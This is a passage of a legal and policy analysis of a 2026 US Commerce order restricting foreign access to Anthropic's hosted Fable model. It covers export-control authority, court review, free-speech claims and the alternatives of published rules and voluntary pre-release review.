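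This argument works for only a minority of answers. A nurse in Lyon who asks Fable to translate a leaflet, for example, gets no information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. The Harvard Law Review essay observes that Lutnick didn't mention individual answers. He also didn't name the items they might relate to. The essay also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal anything. An answer that Fable hasn't given yet is at most potential access.

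To justify barring all answers because some are dangerous, the government would have to argue from prevention. It would say that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, so it had to stop them all. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would need this justification, which depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. An export attorney writing in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds it persuasive, reasoning that officials stop the deemed export first and settle the technical merits later. That is sensible in an emergency but an awkward reading of a licensing rule. Under section 744.22, BIS may act on a risk that an item will end up with the wrong user, but nothing in the accounts of that section suggests that it may also act on a risk that a harmless service will occasionally produce an export.

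Commerce could fall back on distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. A foreign laboratory that sends Fable enough questions can reproduce some of its abilities, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign labs of doing this. On this view, access amounts to a slow release of the model. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that engineers can also, with difficulty, work back from object code to source code, yet the EAR don't treat showing someone object code as a deemed export. That reply is incomplete, because sending object code abroad does count as an export. A better objection is that distillation takes a very large number of questions, so it might justify a limit on bulk use, but it doesn't explain why one question from Paris should need a license.

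The government has a much stronger case for controlling access by foreign employees who can open the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay concedes that such access is probably a release of technology, and Rozenshtein agrees that a control on weights would cover these employees, though he adds that it might bar the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Copying weights to a server in Germany is also an export in the ordinary sense of sending something abroad, so Commerce could require a license for that too. But a provider that lost its German servers could serve users in Paris from Virginia, and the 2014 opinion would then apply directly.

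The weakest step in the argument is the claim that every use of a hosted model is an export. The order depended on that claim for nearly all its effect, since few of the people who lost access to Fable worked for Anthropic.

### Whether the cited powers reach every foreigner

Suppose the government won both of those arguments. It would still need a power broad enough for a worldwide order.

Section 4817 is attractive because it has no list of countries. It also suits urgent action because it provides for interim controls, such as notice to a particular person. An official facing a new danger from a new technology could reasonably think that Congress had this situation in mind. An export control expert told Reuters, in the story carried by the Miami Herald, that Commerce had never used the power.

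Section 4817 requires the government first to identify emerging technologies through a process that involves several agencies and gives the public a chance to comment. In Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick on June 18 whether Commerce had followed that process before it treated the two models as emerging technology and, if not, on what authority it had skipped it. Commerce sent its letter three days after the models' launch, so there had been no public comment on them.

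In July, BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, S&P Global reported. He said is-informed letters don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that license applications get. That may be right about is-informed letters in general, but it doesn't answer the objection, because Section 4817 requires agencies to work together on identifying the technology before BIS notifies a company. The government's better argument is that "interim" controls would be pointless if they had to wait for the full process. But "interim" can equally describe a temporary control on a technology that the agencies have already identified.

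BIS can use Section 744.22(b) for any item subject to the EAR, listed or not, without notice or comment, and needs to find only an "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use. Mayer Brown accepts that Fable's reported hacking abilities gave that finding a factual basis. But the section is tied to named countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to restrict users in France, Japan and Canada, along with foreigners living in the United States.

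The best argument for that leap is the risk of diversion, in which an item sold to a permitted buyer ends up with a forbidden one. Exporters already face this problem with chips, which can reach China through a third country. A Chinese military-intelligence officer would probably open a Claude account under an identity in Singapore or Boston, so a license requirement that applied only to accounts in China would miss him.

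That reasoning would support requiring a license wherever BIS had some sign of diversion. It is much less convincing as grounds for a worldwide requirement, because BIS can cite a risk of diversion for almost anything sold online, and every control aimed at particular countries would become a worldwide one. The section also refers to specific exports, and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented. It explains that when Commerce had notified companies individually before, as in its letters to chip exporters, it had normally named particular buyers in China that might be involved in weapons programs, and had often followed up with public rules.

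Citing the two sections together doesn't solve the problem, because Commerce needs the worldwide reach of section 4817 and the speed of section 744.22, and neither section provides both. A narrower order would have been easier to defend. If Lutnick had required a license only for users in the listed countries, or for customers BIS had reason to suspect, section 744.22 would have covered the recipients, though the lawyer would still have had to show an export.

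Section 744.6 of the EAR might avoid even that, because it restricts what Americans may do for certain foreign users, including services that involve no export. BIS warned in its 2009 opinion that under this section a cloud provider needs a license if it knows that its service will directly assist missile programs in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. In 2021 BIS extended the section to support for military-intelligence users in the listed countries. Commerce could use it, without having to prove that an answer is technology, to stop Anthropic from knowingly serving a Chinese military-intelligence unit. The drawback for the government is that the section requires knowledge. BIS defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, but a provider with millions of unidentified customers is not aware of a high probability that any given one is a spy.

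Outside export control, the government could also use the sanctions that the Treasury Department imposes under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. These can cover services directly, and the Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based ones. But Congress has barred the use of that act against "informational materials". According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Fable and its answers arguably qualify, and this route is even shakier than the one Lutnick took.

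### What the Remote Access Security Act implies

Five months before the June order, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have settled much of the dispute. The vote on January 12, 2026, was 369 to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators of both parties have sponsored a companion bill.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item, over a network, from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The bill adds remote access to the activities covered throughout ECRA, including its penalty provisions, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Commerce would have to keep congressional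 committees informed of planned regulations but would not need their approval.

A user in Paris who sends a question to a model in Virginia easily fits this definition, as does a foreign student who sends one from Boston. The government would no longer have to show that Fable's answers contain technology or that access amounts to a release. It would still have to show that the model is an item subject to American jurisdiction, and the weights give the government a good basis for doing so.

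The speeches in the Congressional Record (2026) were mainly about Chinese companies that rent American chips in foreign data centers. One supporter, Bill Huizenga, summed up the aim as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Another, Michael Baumgartner, told the House that the bill covered foreign persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, and he apparently believed it was limited to them. But the text that the House passed applies to any foreign person, so a Commerce Secretary could use it against users in Canada.

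The bill counts against the June order because the bill's supporters believed existing law left a gap. The sponsor, Mike Lawler, said physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said more cautiously that the laws "do not explicitly cover" it. But one chamber's opinion in 2026 can't determine the meaning of a 2018 statute, and Congress sometimes legislates to remove a doubt without conceding that existing law has a gap. The government could also argue that the gap concerns rented chips, the subject of the 2009 opinion, and that a model's answers raise a different question.

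WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the statute. That will make it hard for BIS to persuade a judge that it already had the power. In November 2026 BIS nonetheless went ahead with its rule on remote access to chips without waiting for the Senate. WilmerHale reads the rule as a significant exception to the 2009 guidance. BIS attached the new license requirement to physical chips going to data centers, so it could still say that it was regulating exports of hardware. It cannot make that argument when the restricted item is a model on a server in Virginia.

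The Senate had still not passed the Remote Access Security Act in mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. On December 4, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other export control bills to the annual defense act, which Congress reliably passes. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions to stop Chinese AI firms from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centers. As Eastland describes them, these provisions would give Commerce no new legal basis for an order about who may use Fable. If the Senate hasn't passed the Remote Access Security Act by the time the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to start again in the House.

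## Defending an order against legal challenge

The weak points in Commerce's reading of export law matter only if someone can get a judge or an allied government to act on them. Anthropic didn't try. One of its customers did, but the government withdrew the June order before any judge ruled on it. Challengers to the next order will probably argue that it regulates people outside the United States, that Commerce had no authority to issue it, and that it restricts speech. The argument about authority looks strongest, but courts have very little room to consider it.

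### Grounds for regulating conduct abroad

International law allows a state to make rules about conduct that has a recognized connection with it. Territory is the most secure connection, so France may regulate whatever happens in France, whoever does it. Nationality is almost as secure, so France may also regulate French citizens and companies abroad. The effects ground is more contested. It allows a state to regulate foreigners abroad whose conduct causes substantial harm at home, and American courts have used it against foreign cartels since 1945. The protective ground covers a few acts that threaten the state itself, such as forging its currency. Regulating conduct outside a state's territory is called extraterritorial control, and other governments object to it most when it binds their own citizens and companies.

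Lutnick's letter told an American company what it could do with its own product, so the US could claim jurisdiction over everything Anthropic did based on the company's nationality. It could usually claim territorial jurisdiction too because, as Tech Policy Press points out, the leading American models typically run on servers in the United States. A user in Paris lost access to Fable, but the order placed no duty on her under American law. Even AI Village, a community of security researchers who helped draft the open letter against the order, grants in *On Fable and Export Controls* that states have a right to regulate their companies.

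The legal position is less clear when the server is in Germany. Germany has territorial authority over the machine, and if it ordered Anthropic to keep serving German customers, the company would face contradictory orders from two states, each with good legal grounds. International law has no settled way of deciding which order takes priority. In practice the US order would probably prevail, because Anthropic could shut the model off from San Francisco before German officials had drafted an order.

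Rules that bind foreign re-exporters are much harder to defend. If a Dutch company resells a server full of American chips to a customer in Indonesia, the seller isn't American and the sale takes place outside the United States. The US claims authority because the chips are American, but most governments don't accept that goods keep a nationality when they change owners. The US could instead invoke the effects doctrine or the protective principle, but it would then have to explain how one sale in Indonesia harms or threatens it.

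### How allies refused such claims

Western Europe had this argument with the United States in 1982. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licenses, even if they had already signed contracts.

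European governments told their companies to deliver anyway. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to ship its compressors, and the Commerce Department retaliated by cutting it off from American goods. Britain used a 1980 statute to forbid several companies to comply. The European Community sent Washington a legal protest, arguing that goods and technology have no nationality and that a subsidiary belongs to the country where it is incorporated. In September a Dutch court ordered Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, to deliver seismic equipment meant for the Soviet Union. The court found that the nationality, effects and protective principles of jurisdiction did not justify the American rule. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November.

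The legal protest was aimed at the June extension. An order requiring Anthropic to stop serving foreigners is closer to the December 1981 ban on exports by American companies. It could resemble the June extension if a European subsidiary held the contracts and ran the servers. But that subsidiary would be in a weaker position than Dresser France, which had already built compressors that the French government could order it to ship. An AI company's subsidiary has little to deliver once its parent withdraws the model, unless it holds the weights and can run them by itself.

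Europe's second refusal was a blocking statute, a law that forbids a country's own companies to obey certain foreign laws. In 1996 Congress passed the Helms-Burton Act, which let Americans sue foreign companies that used property confiscated by Cuba, and another act that penalized foreign investment in Iranian and Libyan energy. The EU responded that November with Regulation 2271/96, which bars European companies from complying with the American laws listed in its annex, stops foreign judgments based on those laws from taking effect in the EU, and lets companies recover damages. American presidents suspended the right to sue over Cuban property until 2019. When the US restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU added them to the annex, but many large European companies left Iran anyway because they needed American banks and customers more than Iranian business.

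The blocking statute would not have helped the user in Paris, because American export control law isn't on the EU's list and Lutnick's letter didn't require European companies to do anything. The statute could matter if American providers asked their business customers to screen staff. A German company that kept its Indian engineers off Fable to satisfy a contract would be applying an American nationality rule to its own employees in Germany. In 2021 the EU's highest court held, in a case between Bank Melli Iran and Telekom Deutschland, that the ban on complying with listed foreign laws can apply even when no American authority has given the company a direct order. If the EU added export controls to its list, the ban could apply to the German company too.

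International law would not help a challenger much in an American court. Judges try to read unclear statutes to respect international law, but ECRA expressly covers reexports and foreign persons. An ally that objects would have to take the matter up with Washington directly.

### The Legion LegalTech suit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes legal drafting and case management software, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On June 23, 2026, it filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225, in federal court in Washington. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded ECRA, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the usual basis for challenging federal agencies. It asked the judge to set the order aside and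 said it would seek a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the order during the case.

In CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a small company can't recover the ground it loses while a competitor has better tools. Legion chose that wording because a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must show irreparable harm. It also had to show that the government had caused its loss, although Lutnick had written only to Anthropic. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes Legion's answer: "Anthropic took no independent action to restrict Legion's access". This was clearly right for the Canadians. The government could have replied that the letter left Legion's American staff free to use Fable, and that they lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners.

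According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Legion's complaint invoked the emergency powers act's exception for "informational materials", which federal judges used in 2020 to stop Commerce from banning the video app TikTok. But Lutnick relied on ECRA and the EAR, which don't contain that exception.

Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said he sued because the order set a dangerous precedent and the government could do the same to OpenAI or anyone else, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. No court considered this argument. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on July 7, a week after Lutnick withdrew the order, that Legion had dropped its claims.

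Legion might have been able to continue its suit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man pursue his suit over the No Fly List after the government had taken him off it, because officials hadn't shown that they wouldn't put him back for the same reasons. Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement, so Legion could have made a similar argument. But Legion had its model back and little reason to pay for a precedent that would mostly benefit others. The government can probably end other challenges the same way, by withdrawing an order that is going badly in court, because a customer that regains access will usually drop its suit.

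### What a court may ask

Under the APA, a judge can review whether an agency followed the required procedure, whether the evidence supports its decision and whether its reasoning makes sense. Congress removed most of this review for export controls. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure*, the APA's rules on public notice and comment, agency hearings and judicial review don't apply to functions exercised under ECRA, with narrow exceptions. The Freedom of Information Act, section 552, still applies, so people can sue for documents, although ECRA keeps much licensing information confidential. In September 2026 a nonprofit sued for documents about the government's broader review of frontier models, which it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

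A challenger can still argue that an order is *ultra vires*, meaning that the agency exceeded the power Congress gave it. The D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard that is. Commerce had put a spinning mill in Xinjiang on the Entity List, which generally bars foreign parties from receiving American exports, for using forced labor. The mill argued that ECRA allowed listing for threats such as weapons and terrorism but not for human rights abuses. The court ruled against the mill, saying a challenger must show that the agency acted "in excess of its delegated powers and contrary to a specific prohibition" that is clear and mandatory. An ordinary misreading of the statute isn't enough. The court also gave the executive extra deference because the case concerned foreign affairs and national security.

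The decision binds the trial court where Legion sued. A company could sue in another part of the country, but the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) also took a narrow view of these claims in a case about a license for storing nuclear waste. According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory Body Can Issue Licenses*, the majority called such a claim a "Hail Mary pass", a phrase Justice Kavanaugh coined as an appeals judge in 2009.

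This test makes a large difference to the objections that lawyers raised against the June order.

| Objection | Where the limit comes from | Prospects in the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce skipped the process for identifying emerging technologies | ECRA, section 4817 | The best of the statutory claims, because the section sets out required steps |
| Using a hosted model is not an export | ECRA's definition of "export", and more detailed rules in the EAR | Difficult, because a definition is not obviously a prohibition |
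| Section 744.22 covers only military-intelligence users in named countries | EAR | Poor, because the judges doubted that a breach of regulations counts |
| The jailbreak was minor | The facts | Very poor, because a factual mistake is not enough |

The government can also answer the objection about section 4817 by citing a clause in ECRA that lets the Secretary take any further step needed to carry out the act, as long as no law forbids it. The D.C. Circuit relied on that clause to uphold the mill's listing. Lutnick's letter cited other powers, but a government lawyer would surely add this one. A challenger could reply that the clause helps Commerce carry out controls on exports but doesn't let it decide that something else is an export. That question will probably decide a future case. The mill's case didn't raise it, since nobody doubted that selling goods to a mill in China was an export.

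The D.C. Circuit's ruling also weakens Mayer Brown's argument that the House's Remote Access Security Act implies a gap in existing law. The mill had argued similarly from a pending human rights bill. The court replied that Congress may legislate simply to settle a dispute, and that a later bill is not a legitimate guide to what an earlier statute means.

In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended giving courts more say by repealing the APA exemption in the export statute of the time, while still tailoring judicial review to protect foreign policy. Congress kept an exemption when it passed ECRA in 2018. In a law review comment on the Entity List, Moloney (2025) proposes that BIS keep its authority but give listed companies factual reasons and cite the provisions it relies on. Officials have practical reasons to want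 to avoid review, because they often have to act fast and on secret evidence. But the June dispute depended on a technical finding that outsiders could test, and the exemption kept a judge from asking the government for its evidence under the APA.

### A claim of retaliation

The exemption covers only the APA, so Anthropic could still have argued that the government violated the Constitution by punishing it for its views. It has made that argument against the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, with mixed results. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the label under one statute. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, and wrote that "national security is not a blank check" for doing so, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). The government's official justification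 for its three actions was a four-page memorandum written after two of them. On September 25, a divided D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a different statute. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court asked only whether the security concern was reasonable. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

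The government would have more evidence to support the June order than it had before Judge Lin, because Amazon's warning and the calls with Amodei came before the letter. Its different treatment of Anthropic's competitors would be harder to explain. Rozenshtein noted that officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to drop the company. The best protection for a future order is a dated memorandum, written before the letter goes out, that sets out the evidence and explains why it does or doesn't apply to rival models.

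### Free speech and source code

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticized the June order by comparing it to the export controls on encryption that EFF fought in the 1990s. That fight produced the slogan "code is speech", and EFF argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns. The comparison is based on two cases about source code.

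The government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an export license to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. It also held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, they faced no firm deadline once an application went to the president, and rejected applicants couldn't get meaningful review in court. The panel stressed that its ruling did not cover all software. The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, and the case ended without a new one. Other courts have still cited the opinion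 widely, although it has no legal force, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course. The Commerce Department let him export the code printed in a book but required a license for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to share information and ideas about programming. The court added that code also performs functions, so the government may regulate it for reasons unrelated to the ideas it expresses if the burden on speech is no greater than necessary. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules met that standard, because the government had since changed them.

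Neither case would much help a company or user denied hosted access. Bernstein and Junger wanted other people to read their code, whereas Anthropic keeps its code and weights secret. The cases would be more useful to a developer whom the government barred from publishing an open-weight model, though opinions differ even there. *Lawfare*'s article on *Bernstein* argues that weights are not speech, because people use them to run a model and not to communicate with one another. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on the litigation risks of licensing models, also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights.

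A challenger would do better to argue that the model's answers are speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), from a think tank that opposes much technology regulation, criticizes an early ruling in which a judge was not ready to accept that "words strung together by an LLM are speech". Another Lawfare article goes further, treating language models themselves as "pure speech", which would make almost any restriction very hard to justify. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that limits on API access would be a prior restraint. The question remains open. Judge Lin protected Anthropic's public criticism of the government, but Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* notes that she did not decide whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are speech.

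Even if the answers are speech, most of the people the order cut off would have no First Amendment claim. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and the same reasoning would exclude the user in Paris. The Indian student in Boston could sue, as could an American on holiday in Rome, because the Constitution protects both of them and the right to free speech includes a right to receive information. Anthropic could sue as the speaker, and a customer like Legion could claim the right to receive Fable's answers, at least for its American staff.

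The government would answer that it was restricting a hacking tool, not an opinion. It could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to give even peaceful training to listed terrorist groups, and the 2025 ruling upholding the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or close it in the US. Both times the justices deferred heavily to the government on security. But Congress wrote both laws and aimed them at particular foreign groups or adversaries. Lutnick acted by letter and cut off every foreigner, including people in the United States who have constitutional rights, for every kind of question.

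The APA exemption greatly helps the government against statutory claims, but it would hurt the government against a claim of prior restraint. The *Bernstein* panel objected to a licensing system with open-ended discretion and no effective judicial review, and the June letter had no criteria, no deadline for a decision and no appeal. Vagle argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The same precaution makes sense for hosted access. If Commerce told the company what it had to fix, promised a decision within a few weeks and allowed an appeal to a judge who could see the classified evidence, the government would lose little time in an emergency and could defend the order much better. Limiting the order to hacking-related uses,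 or to users whom officials have some reason to suspect, would help still more because the government would have far less to justify.

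## Choosing between a private letter, a published rule and voluntary review

Commerce stopped Fable with a private letter to one company. It could instead have published a rule for every developer, or relied on the voluntary review of new models that President Trump had ordered ten days earlier. The three options differ in how fast officials can act, whom they bind, whether a company can predict what will happen to it, and who can make officials explain themselves.

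### A private letter

An is-informed letter binds a company as soon as it arrives. BIS sends these letters without the approval of other departments, its chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. Speed is the main reason to choose a letter. Anthropic says the binding order on June 12 came less than five hours after the first call. Officials also don't have to tell the public what a model can do, which matters if the evidence would help attackers, and they can withdraw a letter as easily as they sent it.

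A private letter can leave much unexplained. On June 18, four members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions that fairly summarize what this one omitted. They asked about his legal authority, the factual basis for the military-intelligence risk, and which offices and outside evaluators were behind the technical tests. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether Commerce had tested all of them against one standard. They wanted to know what criteria Commerce would use to withdraw the requirement or grant a license, how long that would take, and who in the administration would decide. Finally, they asked whether other developers had received such letters or should expect them. They requested answers by June 26.

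In his testimony, Kessler denied that the decision was "based on a phone call", but S&P Global's account of the hearing contains no criteria for sending or lifting a letter, and Lutnick named none when he withdrew the requirement. A developer whose model is about as capable as Fable therefore can't tell from the public record whether it will get a letter too.

Members of both parties objected. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinize the agency's policies rather than fund more enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". He may be right in general, but the complaint was mostly about missing criteria, and publishing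 a page of them would add very little burden.

The committee was holding a budget hearing, and BIS wanted to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. Because courts can review little under ECRA, Congress's control of that money is probably the strongest check on how BIS uses its letters.

### A published rule

BIS can issue rules quickly. ECRA exempts most export rules, though not those under section 4817, from the usual public comment period, so they can take effect the day they are published. In August 2022 BIS sent the chipmaker Nvidia a letter restricting sales of its best AI chips to China, and six weeks later it published a rule that covered every exporter. This was nearly as fast as a letter alone, and Nvidia's competitors soon knew the standard. BIS has not followed the June letter with a similar rule.

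Companies would benefit mainly from early notice. A developer that knew a planned model would need a license for foreign users could build a nationality check during training, warn its customers, or decide to release a weaker version abroad. Officials would also have time to consider exemptions. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed export rule because it worried about the effect on business in the United States. Lutnick's first letter had no such exemption.

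The difficult part of writing a rule is setting the threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long stated public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She thinks officials could do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review. Rules usually set the threshold by the amount of computing used in training instead, since a developer knows it in advance. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations, and a draft American bill uses 10^26, as did the abandoned rule on model weights.

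De Mooy also explains that the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to its danger, because developers can train just under the threshold, get the same ability from less computing as methods improve, or add abilities after the main training run with little extra computing. Suppose that a model with worrying hacking skills takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today, and that better methods halve the requirement every year. In two years an equally capable model will take 0.5 × 10^26 operations and fall below the American threshold, although it will be just as dangerous. She would therefore use a computing threshold only to decide which models to test for dangerous abilities.

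A threshold based on ability would be more accurate but less predictable, because nobody can be sure how well a model hacks until it exists. A developer could still make a reasonable guess about its next model by comparing its last one with the published description.

A government has good reason to keep some details of a review secret. If the test questions leaked, a developer could train its model to do well or badly on them. If the test used unfixed software flaws, publishing it would reveal them to attackers. Developers also need to keep their designs from competitors. But officials could publish the maximum length of a review, the right of appeal and the qualifications for early access without revealing anything about the tests or the designs.

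### Voluntary review, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Most of its provisions cover defending computer networks, but Section 3 sets out how the government may review a model before release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, had to develop a classified benchmark, a standard test of how well AI models can hack. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
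2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development meets that definition. The NSA director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", on terms that protect the developer's secrets.
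4. The developer and the government together choose those trusted partners, organizations that get the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.
5. Nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory license or approval for developing or releasing a model.

Industry representatives had objected that a longer timeline would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The 30-day limit protects against delay less than it seems to, because it covers only the government's access in step 3. Trump set no limit on how long the NSA may take to decide whether a model is covered, or on how long trusted partners may have the model before the public does. If a company plans to give its partners a model on September 30, the government's access can start no earlier than August 31, but the public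 might not get the model until November.

The disclaimer in step 5 also applies only to Section 3. Elsewhere in the order, Trump left the agencies' existing legal powers intact, including Commerce's power over exports. Commerce has only a consulting role in designing the review. Even if the NSA found nothing wrong with a model, Lutnick could still send its developer a letter the next day.

Putting an intelligence agency in charge has also drawn criticism. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and then judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It suggests that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the tests, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling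 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a government store of sensitive details about many companies' models would attract spies. The NSA may also want more access than the order implies. One of its top officials said in August that it wants access to "all" AI models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

The agencies finished the framework on time, at the start of August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed this on August 3 but gave no details. The next day, officials briefed a handful of technology companies and told them the government would not publish the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* describes a worry in the industry that companies that weren't briefed won't volunteer for a review they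 know so little about.

In September more than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the text of the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories and leaves everyone else uninformed, since officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The framework was still secret in mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Even if parts of the test must stay secret, it is hard to see how national security benefits when small developers don't know how to apply.

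The large advantage of review before release over the June letter is that nobody depends on an unreleased model yet, so a delay makes users wait for an improvement but doesn't take away a tool they already use. The main weakness of such a review is that it can't catch a problem that appears after launch. The government had tested Fable before June 9, and Amazon's researchers still got past the safeguards two days later.

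### How voluntary the review is

The executive order does not penalize a company that stays out of voluntary review. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden expect such a company to be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts or early access to other companies' models as a trusted partner. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, predicts that a scheme most large companies join will become the standard for judging the rest.

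Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that does not follow the pathway in the June order, and that the companies now know it. BIS sends the is-informed letters, so his answer linked them to a review that Trump had presented as optional.

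Kessler's answer and the disclaimer don't strictly contradict each other, because the executive order creates no duty to take part and BIS had its export powers long before the order. But section 744.22 requires BIS to find a risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, and a refusal to join a review is no evidence of that. BIS could reasonably say that it worries more about a powerful model nobody in government has tested. It could not lawfully send a letter simply to punish a refusal, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether a letter came from concern or punishment, because letters are private and judges can hardly review them.

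OpenAI faced similar pressure within two weeks of the June 12 letter. On June 26, the day Commerce let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government requested this. About 20 organizations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and OpenAI didn't name them.

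Accounts differ on how much control officials had. OpenAI wrote publicly only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) quotes a memo, obtained by The Information, in which chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Altman's public remark on X supports the memo. He wrote that he had no quarrel with thorough safety testing, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*). *US Govt Requests OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Rollout To Approved Partners* reports that Lutnick and officials from two White House offices took part in the discussions.

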